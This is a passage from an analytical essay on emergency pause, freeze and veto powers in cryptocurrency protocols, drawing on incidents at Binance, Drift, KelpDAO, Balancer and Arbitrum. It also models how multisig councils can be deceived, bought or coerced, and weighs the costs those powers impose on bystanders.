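The firms' loss estimates differ partly because asset prices changed. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that TRM valued the assets at $6.36 billion when the attacker took them, but at $6.23 billion when it published its report. The firms also counted different transfers. TRM covered ten blockchains and Elliptic eleven, while Blockaid's early estimate of $5.5 billion covered six.

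The frozen totals changed as the response continued. Novaknown's figure of $1.8 billion covers the first freeze by each issuer, at 21:01 and 21:04. By 21:25 the issuers' chief executives had announced freezes totalling more than $2.3 billion. Binance gave a rough early estimate of $3 billion the next day, and its 3 November figure of $2.85 billion is still subject to correction.

Estimates of what the attacker kept vary more widely. TRM estimates about $2.4 billion, which Novaknown describes as ether and bitcoin. Donnelly counts $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze, which probably includes other tokens.

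Most of the money had left Binance before anyone froze any of it. Most of the transfers took about 20 minutes, according to TRM's published analysis, cited in the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). So the 44 percent measures how much of the stolen money other companies froze, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how well Binance prevented the theft.

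Frozen money may also take a long time to reach its owner. On 22 November, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that Binance would not confirm how much it had received back. By then, Elliptic had traced $149 million in bitcoin to mixing transactions, and another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. Customers' main protection was Binance's promise to cover the losses itself, which few protocols could afford to make.

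### Stopping the next theft

KelpDAO's pause on 18 April 2026 prevented a theft, but only after a much larger one had succeeded. KelpDAO issues rsETH, the ether-based token backing the loans whose liquidation Compound later paused. At 17:35 UTC, an attacker used a forged message to make KelpDAO's bridge release 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, in one transaction.

KelpDAO's emergency multisig paused the contracts at 18:21. The attacker tried to take another 40,000 rsETH at 18:26 and again at 18:28, and both attempts failed. At the same price, those tokens were worth about $100 million. If the keyholders had needed ten minutes longer, the loss could have been about a third larger.

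The pause did not affect the rsETH that the attacker had already stolen. The attacker deposited stolen rsETH at Aave as collateral and borrowed ether against it. This had the same effect as selling the tokens, because the attacker had no reason to repay the loans. Aave's guardians froze its rsETH markets later that day, which prevented more borrowing but could not recover the ether. Some of the loss therefore threatened Aave's lenders, who had never dealt with KelpDAO. Arbitrum's security council later used its emergency power to seize part of the ether, which created other problems.

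KelpDAO's keyholders had no control over Aave, and Aave's guardians had to learn that the rsETH was stolen before they could refuse it as collateral. After the Binance theft, the attacker held large amounts of many tokens and could likewise have tried to use them as collateral. Crypto Research Regulation Lab reports that Aave restricted new deposits and borrowing across its markets that time.

The attack on Balancer on 3 November 2025 is an unusually direct test of whether having a pause makes a difference. Balancer holds tokens in pools that people trade against. A rounding error in one type of pool let an attacker distort the pool's prices with many tiny trades, then take out far more than they had put in. The attacker took more than $100 million from pools on several blockchains.

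Balancer's designers had made the power to pause each pool expire after a set period, so that users would not have to trust the keyholders forever. That power had expired for the older pools, and nobody could stop the attacker from emptying them. It still worked for newer pools of the same type, and a pause protected them. Because the same attacker exploited the same flaw on the same day, this case is much stronger evidence that the expired power explains the different outcomes than a comparison of unrelated thefts would be.

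The pause could help because the attacker emptied the pools one after another. An attacker who started with a newer pool could have emptied it in the first transaction, before anyone knew about the flaw. Whether a pause saves the money in a given pool therefore depends on the order in which the thief attacks them, which may be one reason why the older survey of attacks found no clear benefit from having a pause.

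Letting the power to pause expire was a reasonable protection against abusive keyholders, but it relied on old code having become safe. The older pools had run for years without anyone exploiting this error.

### Closing the thief's ways out

After the Balancer theft, the team behind the Sonic blockchain froze the attacker's account on that chain, but the attacker got around the freeze and 78.5 percent of the funds there were lost. The freeze apparently stopped the account from sending transactions but didn't block the tokens themselves. Some tokens let their owner sign a permission that another account can submit, so the attacker could use a second account to move them. Binance's suspension of withdrawals had the same weakness, because it blocked the usual way of moving funds but the attacker had another.

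A freeze by a token's issuer is harder to get around, since the token's own contract rejects transfers from the blocked address. StakeWise, whose tokens were among those stolen from Balancer, was even able to take back tokens worth about $19 million. But an issuer can freeze or take back only its own tokens. If the thief has already exchanged them, a freeze affects whoever holds them now or comes too late to help.

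At Venus, the lending protocol that had faced a governance attack in 2021, the attackers never got the stolen money out of the protocol. On 2 September 2025 they tricked one of its largest users into signing a transaction that gave them control over his account, then took over about $13 million of his assets in a single transaction. Venus's code worked as intended, and a pause could have prevented the theft only if somebody had triggered it in advance.

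The stolen assets were still deposited at Venus, where they backed the attackers' own loans. Venus paused the protocol about 20 minutes after the theft, which kept the attackers from withdrawing the assets. An emergency vote then authorised the forced liquidation of the attackers' position, and Venus recovered the assets about 12 hours after the theft. Votes usually take days or weeks, but the pause had removed the need to hurry. Other users could not use the protocol normally during the pause.

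Venus responded 26 minutes faster than KelpDAO, but speed doesn't fully explain why Venus recovered the money. Venus controlled the contracts that held the stolen funds, so even a pause an hour after the theft would have worked if the attackers had not yet withdrawn. KelpDAO's attacker received tokens that Aave would accept as collateral, and a pause at KelpDAO could not control what happened to them. KelpDAO would have lost the first 116,500 rsETH even if it had paused one minute after the theft.

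Halting a whole blockchain blocks more ways to move stolen funds than freezing an account or a token. In 2022, an attacker used a flaw in BNB Chain's bridge to create about $570 million in new tokens, which led the chain to halt. Early estimates reported by Fortune (2022) were that $100 million to $110 million had already left the chain. The halt came too late to prevent the theft, but it trapped roughly four-fifths of the proceeds.

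Cronos, another blockchain, halted during a theft from the lending protocol Tectonic in August 2026. Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reports that the chain then returned to an earlier state, erasing the theft from its record. The reversal could not undo transfers that had reached other blockchains. Some of the proceeds had already become ether on Ethereum, and on 2 September one of the thief's wallets sent 600 ether to Tornado Cash.

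## What happens when veto holders are deceived, bought or coerced?

When a protocol lets a few people act within minutes, attackers need to target only those people. On 1 April 2026, attackers used the powers of Drift's security council to take about $295 million from the exchange. Two of the council's five members had unknowingly signed control of the protocol over to the attackers.

Nobody had bribed or threatened the two signers, and either could have refused. They met four of the five conditions for oversight but lacked understanding. In other cases, attackers have stolen keys or bought enough votes to win, and a court has ordered keyholders to act.

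### Six months of preparation at Drift

Drift let people trade with borrowed money and held about $309 million just before the attack, according to the research firm Four Pillars. Its security council could appoint the protocol's administrator, who could accept new kinds of collateral, choose where prices came from and set limits on withdrawals. Any two council members could approve a change, and it took effect immediately.

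In an update after the theft, Drift traces the preparations to autumn 2025, when people posing as a trading firm approached its contributors at a conference. Over the next six months they met contributors in person in several countries, discussed strategy with them on Telegram and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They also shared links to code and apps, as real trading firms do. Drift thinks that one contributor may have copied a malicious code repository and that another installed a fake wallet app. Opening the repository in a code editor may have been enough to run the attackers' program.

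The team giving this account has a reason to make the attackers look exceptionally capable, and Gizmodo (2026) reports that some observers blamed the team for incompetence or worse. But the state connection has outside support, since Drift (2026) says in a June update that Mandiant, the forensics firm it hired, attributed the attack to a North Korean group called UNC6862.

The attackers also needed the signatures to stay valid until they were ready to use them. A signed transaction on Solana normally must refer to a recent block, and the network rejects it after about 90 seconds. A "durable nonce" replaces the recent block with a number stored in a special account, and the transaction stays valid until somebody changes that number. This is useful for signing on an offline computer, but BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that a signer cannot withdraw an approval unless whoever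 controls that account changes the number. So the attackers could collect approvals one at a time and use them when they liked.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attackers withdraw 10 ether from Tornado Cash to pay for their preparations. They soon create 750 million units of a worthless token, CarbonVote Token. |
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two of them linked to council members. |
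| 27 March | Drift moves to a new council because a member is changing. The approvals collected so far stop working. |
| 30 March | A durable nonce account appears for a member of the new council. |
| 1 April, about 16:05 | The attackers use two stored approvals to take control. |
| 1 April, about 18:10 | Drift warns users to stop depositing. |
| 1 April, 18:31 | Drift pauses the protocol. |

The change of council cancelled the attackers' approvals, apparently by luck, but the attackers replaced them in only three days. The security firm Blockaid says four of the five members were new. BlockSec suggests the change may even have helped the attackers, because signers expect unusual administrative requests during a handover.

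On 1 April Drift made a routine test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later the attackers sent two transactions less than two seconds apart. One proposed a new administrator and recorded one member's approval, and the other added the second approval and completed the transfer of control.

SecurityWeek cites an analysis that puts the transfer five hours before the theft, which would have given an alert observer time to react. BlockSec puts the transfer at about 16:05, and *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) dates the first large withdrawal to 16:06:09. Even in the analysis SecurityWeek cites, the second approval came within a second of the first.

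The attackers had spent three weeks trading CarbonVote Token with themselves to give it a price of about $1. As administrators, they listed it as collateral, valued it with a price feed they controlled, and raised the withdrawal limits so high that the limits had no effect. Four Pillars found that they made all these changes in one transaction. They then deposited 785 million of the tokens and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Three firms had audited Drift's code, which worked as designed, but the audits did not cover how the council approved changes.

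Drift's pause came almost two and a half hours after the takeover. Early estimates put the loss at $280 million to $285 million, and Drift's list of the stolen assets totals $295.7 million. In its recovery plan, Drift (2026) values the assets left in the protocol at about $3.8 million. Wormhole, a bridge, delayed two of the attackers' transfers, worth roughly $5 million, and Circle eventually froze another $3.4 million. The attackers converted nearly everything else into ether.

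### Had Drift removed a delay?

Several security firms say that Drift had a timelock until a few days before the attack. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* says that the move to a new council on 27 March eliminated it, and Halborn and Choudhury agree. None of them says how long the delay had been, though Choudhury gives a typical range of 24 to 72 hours.

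Other accounts establish only that there was no delay on 1 April. OneKey's *Drift Exploit Raises Red Flags* (2026) passes on a report that the administrator's key lacked a timelock, without saying whether it had ever had one. Drift's recovery updates present timelocks as a new protection for the relaunch and do not mention an earlier one, which suggests that there may never have been one. But Drift would have little reason to disclose that it had switched one off.

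The attackers' behaviour is also weak evidence that there was no earlier delay. They collected approvals from the old council on 23 March, which would have been much less useful if a takeover had to wait in public for a day or more. They might still have gambled that nobody would look. The claim that a delay was removed remains unproven, but the old council's settings on Solana's public ledger should show who is right.

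If the security firms are right, a routine change of members removed the main protection against a deceived council. A protocol can guard against this by applying the old delay to the appointment of a new council and requiring the new council's delay to be at least as long.

### Signers who saw one transaction and signed another

The theft of nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 was the largest in cryptocurrency at the time. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, blames North Korea for it. Bybit kept the money in a multisig wallet built by the company Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website that Bybit's signers used to review transactions. The altered code activated only for chosen targets, so other customers saw nothing unusual.

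Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The transaction they signed replaced the program controlling their wallet with one written by the attackers. Each signer approved it on a separate hardware device, but the devices showed technical data that did not make the change obvious. The attackers never obtained the signers' keys, and all the required signers approved the transaction that made the theft possible.

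Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, had lost about $50 million in a similar way in October 2024. Its multisig needed 3 of 11 signatures. A month earlier, somebody posing as a former contractor had sent a Radiant developer a file to review, and the malware inside spread when the developer shared the file with colleagues. On the day of the theft, infected computers displayed ordinary transactions but sent different ones to the signers' hardware devices. The wallet software then reported errors, so the signers tried again and gave the attackers more signatures. Such errors were so common that nobody found them suspicious.

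Radiant's team simulated the transactions before signing them. The simulations looked normal because they tested the transactions shown on screen, but different ones reached the hardware devices. Drift initially linked its own attackers to the Radiant theft because of how funds moved and the false identities the attackers used. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* repeats the link, but Mandiant later attributed the Drift attack to a different group from the one it had blamed for Radiant, so the connection is now less certain.

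### Stolen keys

The Ronin bridge required approval from five of its nine validators, but in March 2022 attackers needed to break into only one company. Sky Mavis, which made the game the bridge served, ran four of the validators. In late 2021 it had also received permission to sign for a fifth, run by the game's community organisation, to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission.

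The attackers obtained all five signatures through Sky Mavis and took about $600 million in two transactions on 23 March. The company discovered the theft on 29 March, after a user was unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. A two-day delay on large withdrawals would have expired four days earlier, so it could have prevented the theft only if somebody had been watching the queue.

A phone call explaining the transaction could have stopped the signers at Drift and Bybit from approving it. Such a call doesn't help when an attacker has stolen the keys and can sign without the keyholders. At Ronin, the validators' operators never knew there was anything to approve.

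### Bought votes

In September 2026 an attacker spent $20,200 on voting tokens and gained control of $9.5 million. The tokens belonged to Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos family that had entered maintenance mode in June. They were cheap, but their holders could still vote to take over two applications on the chain, Astroport and Drop. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), which summarises The Defiant's reporting, says that the attacker committed the tokens 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed, leaving opponents almost no time to respond.

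Neutron paused soon after the attack, but some of the proceeds had already reached Cosmos Hub, a separate blockchain. Its validators halted it for about 25 hours and, during the halt, moved the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's native token, to a multisig controlled by companies that run validators. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* gives the amount as 1.73 million ATOM, while Whale Alert gives 1.23 million. The attacker still got away with $1.8 million, around a fifth of the total according to Toon's *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (2026).

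The emergency stop saved four-fifths of the money, which is good by the standards of such stops, but the attacker still made almost ninety times what they paid for the tokens, not counting any resale value. To make the attack unprofitable with a stop alone, the validators would have had to save more than 99.7 percent of the $9.5 million. Stops reduce the damage from bought votes, but they do little to deter attackers when the votes cost so much less than the assets they control. Neutron's applications would have been safer if control over them had moved elsewhere when the tokens lost their value.

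### Court orders

In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million in ether from the Wormhole bridge. A year later the thief was managing some of the proceeds through Oasis, a service for borrowing against cryptocurrency. Security researchers then found that the keyholders of Oasis's multisig could access the assets by changing one of the service's contracts.

On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. The keyholders complied the same day, transferring them to a court-authorised third party. The assets were worth about $225 million, or about $140 million after repayment of the thief's loans.

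Few people would object to the result, but the operation showed that the multisig could take assets from Oasis users, who had chosen a service meant to leave them in control. Oasis described the access as a previously unknown weakness and said the powers behind it existed only to protect users in an attack. A court with authority over the keyholders could make them use any power they had, even if they disagreed with the order.

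Someone choosing a council therefore has to consider where its members live. If most of them are in one country, a single court may be able to compel enough of them to act. Members who hide their identities are harder for courts to reach and for criminals to deceive or threaten. Drift plans to reveal its new signers' identities only to people who need to know them. But users can't check whether anonymous signers work for the same company, or whether one person holds several keys.

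### How many signatures should a council need?

A higher threshold makes it harder to capture a council but also harder to assemble one in an emergency. Suppose an attacker can compromise each of n signers with probability p, and that one signer's fate has no effect on another's. The probability of compromising at least k of them is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. For a 2-of-5 council like Drift's, with p = 0.1, it is easier to subtract the two safe outcomes, in which the attacker compromises nobody or only one person:

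1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.081

The same formula gives the chance that enough signers are available in an emergency if p is the probability that each one responds in time. The table uses p = 0.1 for compromise and p = 0.5 for availability. Both values are illustrative because nobody has good measurements of either probability.

| Signatures needed | Attacker controls enough signers | Enough signers respond in time |
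|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5, as at Drift | 8.1% | 81% |
| 3 of 11, as at Radiant | 9.0% | 97% |
| 5 of 9, as at Ronin | 0.09% | 50% |
| 9 of 12, as on Arbitrum's council | about 1.7 in 10 million | 7% |

Radiant's multisig had more than twice as many members as Drift's but was slightly easier to capture, because each extra member gave an attacker another person to target. Adding signers makes a multisig harder to capture only if the number of required signatures rises enough to compensate.

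The 9-of-12 council looks almost impossible to capture but would miss most emergencies. If its members took turns on call and each responded in time with probability 0.8, the council could act 79 percent of the time, about as often as the 2-of-5 council in the table. Paying people to be available may therefore speed up responses more than lowering the threshold would.

An attacker may also want to prevent a council from acting. Blocking either a 2-of-5 or a 9-of-12 council takes four signers, but the larger council gives the attacker many more people to approach. If each signer independently has a 0.1 probability of being compromised, the chance of blocking the council is 0.05 percent for the smaller one and 2.6 percent for the larger. Signers who are bribed or threatened into doing nothing can claim they were asleep. A high threshold protects well against malicious changes but makes an emergency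 stop easier to sabotage.

### Why signers fail together

In the largest thefts, signers usually failed for the same reason, whereas these calculations assume that they fail independently. If each of Ronin's nine validators had an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of an attacker getting the five signatures needed to control the bridge would have been less than 0.1 percent. But Sky Mavis could provide five signatures, so the chance of capturing the bridge was no lower than the chance of breaking into Sky Mavis. At Bybit, every signer used the same altered website, so one infected computer at another company was enough to deceive them all.

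Suppose that, with probability c, a shared flaw compromises all the signers, and that otherwise they fail independently. The probability of capture becomes

c + (1 − c) × P

If c is only 1 percent, the 2-of-5 council's risk rises from 8.1 to 9.1 percent. The 9-of-12 council's risk rises about 60,000-fold, from about 1.7 in 10 million to 1 percent. Nearly all of the larger council's risk then comes from the shared flaw, so raising the threshold further would reduce it by almost nothing.

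Chainflip, a protocol for exchanging assets between blockchains, is an extreme case. It had 150 validators, each holding part of a signing key, and needed 100 of them to sign. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that the protocol replaced the key every three days. If each validator independently had a 0.1 probability of being compromised, the chance of compromising 100 of them would be less than one in 10⁶⁰.

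An attacker robbed it anyway on 21 November 2026, taking about $12.6 million. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the attacker registered a new validator, used it to connect to existing ones, and exploited a flaw in a networking library to run programs on their machines and copy their parts of the key. Having 150 operators gave little protection because they all ran the same vulnerable software.

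A council can avoid relying on shared software more easily than it can keep its members from being deceived together. Members can use different wallets and computers, but they still talk to each other and trust the same colleagues. At Drift, the attackers spent months getting to know several contributors. A signer who had doubts about the "trading firm" and asked another contributor might well have received an honest recommendation.

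### Delaying the council

Drift plans to enforce timelocks on all critical administrative actions when it relaunches. Four Pillars recommends a delay of at least 48 hours for changes such as appointing an administrator. Such a delay would probably have helped on 1 April, because the two deceived members were honest. If someone had told them what the queued transaction did, they would have had a reason to help cancel it.

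Such a delay works only if someone notices the takeover before any money moves. Drift's public warning came about two hours after the attack began, when most of the assets had already gone. During a delay, there would have been no losses to attract attention. Drift therefore plans to add real-time alerts, which should work well for a change of administrator because such changes are rare and easy for software to recognise.

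A delay helps less with other kinds of capture. The owner of a stolen key can warn the rest of a council, but a voter who bought a majority has no reason to cancel the change they bought it to pass, so someone outside the vote needs a veto. A court can usually wait, so delaying a court-ordered change mainly gives users a chance to leave. Armed robbers are less willing to wait, as bankers in Great Barrington found in 1875, and a delay makes a keyholder less useful as a hostage because the keyholder can't complete a transfer that day.

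The power to pause has to be exempt from the delay, and the exemption works best if the people who can pause the protocol can't also change it.

### Separating the power to stop from the power to change

Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and a malicious pause would cost its users $1 million. If the same 2-of-5 group can pause the protocol and replace its code, an 8.1 percent chance of capture means an expected loss of $8.1 million. If that group can only pause, the expected loss falls to about $81,000. Code changes can then require approval from 9 of 12 other people, which adds about $17 to the expected loss if those people fail independently.

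A 1 percent chance of a shared failure among the twelve would add $1 million instead. The separation is still worthwhile, but most of its remaining cost comes from software, employers and acquaintances that the signers have in common. Two councils offer much less protection than they appear to on a diagram if they have the same members, or if their different members use the same website.

Drift also shows why one administrator should not hold every power to make changes. Its withdrawal limits could have slowed the theft, but the person who listed new collateral could also raise them. Four Pillars argues that a cap on the collateral value of newly listed assets, or a separate delay on changing that cap, would have prevented the attackers from removing every protection in one transaction. Such limits help even after an attacker captures the administrator, provided the administrator can't change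 them.

### Checking what people sign

Drift's new rules require each signer to use a dedicated device and to check each transaction outside the main signing interface before approving it. Choudhury, whose company sells tools for this, recommends simulating every transaction and showing the result through a separate interface. At Bybit, an independent display that translated the instructions into plain language could have shown signers that the "transfer" would replace the wallet's program.

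Radiant's failed simulations show that signers have to examine the exact transaction that the hardware device will sign, using a computer and software that an attacker is unlikely to have compromised as well. Someone also has to understand the result. A label such as "change administrator" would probably alarm most signers, but a harmful setting hidden among routine ones in a proposal may not.

Limiting how long signatures last would also make deception harder to exploit. Drift is removing durable nonces from its signing process, so unused approvals will expire within minutes. An attacker would then have to deceive enough signers at about the same time, instead of collecting their approvals over a week. OtterSec's *Solana multisig security* explains that a transaction can't use a durable nonce if the signer paying its fee has no durable nonce accounts, which gives signers a way to check for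 themselves. Regularly changing the council has a similar effect to limiting signatures, although Drift's attackers recovered from one change in three days.

### Giving affected users a veto

Lido lets the people whose assets are at risk veto changes to its protocol. It stakes users' ether, locking it up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards, and gives them a token called stETH that represents their deposits. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on protocol changes. Someone who bought enough LDO might therefore profit by passing a change that harmed stETH holders.

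Under dual governance, introduced in 2025, stETH holders can object to approved changes by locking their tokens in a contract. At launch, locking 1 percent of the stETH supply delayed the changes by at least five days. The delay grew as more tokens were locked, up to 45 days. If at least 10 percent of the supply was still locked after that, changes had to wait until the objectors had been able to withdraw their ether, a process Lido calls a "rage quit".

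This protects well against bought votes because the attacker's LDO doesn't count towards the veto. An attacker could also buy stETH, but can't use it to cancel other people's objections. The veto also doesn't depend on a fixed list of signers whom someone could deceive or a court could compel. Because the delay lengthens only when people object, ordinary changes don't have to wait 45 days.

The holders still need to notice a harmful change and understand it early enough to lock their tokens. Many people hold stETH through other protocols and may be unable to lock it quickly. Large holders have the most reason to keep watch, but if they all rely on the same security firm, one mistake by that firm could mislead all of them.

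Anyone able to lock 1 percent of the supply could also use the veto to delay a repair for at least five days, and would get the tokens back afterwards. Lido therefore keeps separate committees that can pause parts of the protocol in an emergency or break a prolonged deadlock. The members of these committees hold keys, and an attacker could try to deceive them, as happened with Drift's council.

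## What can emergency powers do to everyone else, and who checks them?

Emergency powers can affect bystanders even when the people who hold them are honest and have not been deceived. In 2026 the security council of Arbitrum, a layer-2 network, twice moved stolen money out of an attacker's account without having the account's key. Other users were able to continue as normal both times, but the same method would work on any account on the network. The main checks on the council are elections, courts and a slow vote on what to do with the money, and they mostly apply after it has acted.

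### Moving money without the key

After the KelpDAO theft on 18 April 2026, the thief left 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, in an account on Arbitrum. People can send instructions to Arbitrum from Ethereum through a contract called the Inbox, which normally stops anyone from sending them in another person's name. The council got round this by changing the Inbox. Its official announcement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes the operation:

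1. Arbitrum's contributors wrote a transaction, which the council's members checked. It needed signatures from nine of the twelve.
2. The transaction installed a new version of the Inbox, with an extra function that could act as any address.
3. That function sent an instruction in the thief's name, which moved the ether to an address for which nobody has a key.
4. The transaction restored the original Inbox.

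The last three steps happened within a single Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the extra function. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) explains that the usual way of looking up a contract's current code would not have revealed the change, although Ethereum's event log recorded it.

The announcement dates the freeze to 11:26pm Eastern Time on 21 April, which must be a day late, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26am on 21 April. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives 11:26pm on 20 April. The council acted about 58 hours after the theft, and it succeeded only because the thief had left the ether in place until then.

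Arbitrum said that law enforcement had supplied information about the thief's identity. *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (index.vn, 2026) quotes a post in which Griff Green, a council member, described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". Token holders took no part in the decision. A public vote would have taken weeks, giving the thief warning and time to move the ether.

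Most people who replied to the announcement on Arbitrum's forum approved of the freeze, but several also asked for rules. They wanted to know what justified bypassing a vote, whether the authorities had to request it, and what would stop the council from doing the same in a less clear case. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limited this ability to recovering stolen money. Another commenter thought the council had acted narrowly, because it had only frozen the ether and left its release to a vote.

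Greenfield is right about the code. The function that sent the ether to the frozen address could just as easily have sent it to a member's own account. Arbitrum says that only a governance vote can move the ether now, but the function can act as any address, including the frozen one. The council could still take the money, but only if nine members agreed to break their word.

### Who owns the frozen money?

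Freezing the ether also brought it within reach of the courts. On 25 April several companies, including Aave Labs and KelpDAO, proposed releasing it to help restore the backing of rsETH, the token involved in the theft. On 1 May the lawyer Charlie Gerstein served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO", the token holders as a body. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the forum thread about the release, said he represented people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea.

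Unchained reports that the families hold three judgments with claims of more than $877 million. Investigators had linked the theft to North Korean hackers, so the families argued that the ether was North Korean property they could collect. A reply in the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread objected that a thief does not own what he steals, which would mean the ether still belonged to rsETH's depositors.

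According to ForkLog, the court papers classed the token holders as a general partnership, whose partners can be personally liable for its obligations. Voting on the ether therefore became a legal risk, and one delegate in the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread abstained from the preliminary vote for this reason. The proposal still passed with 90.96 percent support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), but the notice prevented anyone from carrying it out.

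Aave LLC, an American company owned by Aave Labs, asked the court to cancel the notice. On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett allowed a vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC and protected everyone who took part. The restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, so the company could hold it but not spend it. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* notes that the order left the rest of the dispute undecided. On 13 May the judge asked for further arguments, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026).

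Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, rewrote their proposal to match the order, and voting on the new version closed on 28 May. Voting against it would have left the ether frozen. Token holders could therefore influence where the ether went, but neither vote covered whether the council should have taken it.

The governance team at L2BEAT, an organisation that rates layer-2 networks, voted in favour. Its statement in the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread correctly says that the court had not compelled the token holders to do anything. But the notice had blocked the plan they first approved, so they had to choose between Aave LLC and an indefinite freeze.

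The vote allowed much closer public scrutiny than the freeze. One participant compared the proposal's text with its code and found that the transaction would send 0.05 ether less than the frozen balance. Another explained that the difference, about $100, would pay the network's fee. The check found no error, but nobody outside the council and Arbitrum's contributors could check the April transaction before it ran.

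### The second freeze took four hours

The council used the method again after the Binance theft in October 2026. It moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, out of the attacker's account. The tokens were worth about $31 million at the prices Basis Desk gives for 2 November. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) puts the freeze at 08:08 Hong Kong time on 30 October, about four hours after the first theft.

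The forced transfers also used up the account's next transaction numbers. This invalidated any transactions the attacker had signed in advance with those numbers, so the attacker could not use them to take the assets back.

The October freeze probably came so much sooner because the council had tested a method in April and settled whether using it was acceptable. That experience also removed some of the hesitation that might stop a council from acting in a doubtful case. Elem and Talmon point to a similar pattern in national law, where temporary emergency powers tend to become routine. Israel, for example, has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948.

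Returning the money takes far longer than freezing it. Binance asked for the money on 5 November, in a proposal that estimated the process would take 49 days. Goverland (2026) lists the stages: two weeks of discussion and preliminary voting, three days' notice, a 14-day vote, and 18 days of waiting before the change takes effect. By 2 December, holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour, more than the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December.

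The price of ether fell by about 30 percent between 2 November and 3 December, which cut the value of the frozen ether by $5.7 million. Binance could not have sold it during that time. A freeze can therefore cost the rightful owner money, though the loss matters less if Binance would have kept the ether anyway.

Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that on 1 December a judge in Abu Dhabi's financial centre approved a six-week deadline for handing over funds from the theft. The article lists the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, among those affected. If the six weeks run from the hearing, they end on 12 January, about three weeks after an approved transfer could first take effect. If the token holders had refused the transfer, the foundation might have faced a demand for money it had no power to move.

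Binance's proposal also promises to cover, without limit, any legal costs or claims that the foundation, the council's members or Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, face over the transfer. This is a sensible response to delegates' worries in May about being sued. But few victims could afford to make such a promise, and council members who came to expect it might be more willing to help a large company than a small one. During the May vote, one delegate called for a standing policy on assets frozen by the council, but in November Binance still had to write a one-off proposal with its own legal terms.

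The slow return would be much harder on someone whose account the council had frozen by mistake. According to 品傳媒, submitting a proposal takes at least 1 million ARB in delegated votes, worth about $157,000 at the early November price. The owner would then need 150 million votes in favour and have to wait seven weeks. Binance can manage this, but an ordinary user would depend on a large delegate to take up the case, or on the council to admit its mistake and reverse the transfer itself.

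### What a stop costs bystanders

Arbitrum's freezes were unusually narrow. Other networks have stopped thieves by stopping everyone, or have started that way and narrowed the restriction later.

| Intervention | What stopped | Effect on bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | The whole chain | Nobody could make a transaction |
| Sui, May 2025 | Two of the thief's addresses | Little direct effect |
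| Gnosis Chain, November 2025 | Several major tokens leaving the chain | Holders could not move those tokens elsewhere |
| Flow, December 2025 | The whole chain, then 1,060 addresses | Everyone waited at first, then only the restricted accounts |
| Arbitrum, April and October 2026 | One account each time | Little direct effect |

BNB Chain's halt interrupted every payment, trade and loan on the chain, including any urgent ones. For instance, a borrower whose collateral was losing value could not add more. The validators later also used a narrower tool, a list of blocked addresses written into the chain's software.

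A thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. Validators refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which held $162 million, but everyone else could keep using the network. The validators could no longer freeze the remaining $58 million.

Getting the $162 million back required a change to Sui's software, because a normal transfer needed the thief's signature. Cetus asked for a vote, and votes representing 90.9 percent of the stake were in favour. Stake means the tokens that people have locked up to support validators, so the vote belonged to investors in the network rather than its users. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral. The money went to a multisig wallet that needed four of six signatures, with keys shared between Cetus, the foundation and a security firm.

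Validators of the Flow blockchain halted the network after somebody created counterfeit tokens and took about $3.9 million. They could have returned the chain to an earlier state, but that would have erased legitimate transactions along with the theft. Instead, they restarted it with restrictions on 1,060 addresses, fewer than one in 10,000. A council then destroyed the counterfeit tokens. Elem and Talmon describe the restricted addresses as implicated in the theft, but someone who had unknowingly bought counterfeit tokens might have looked much the same on the public ledger.

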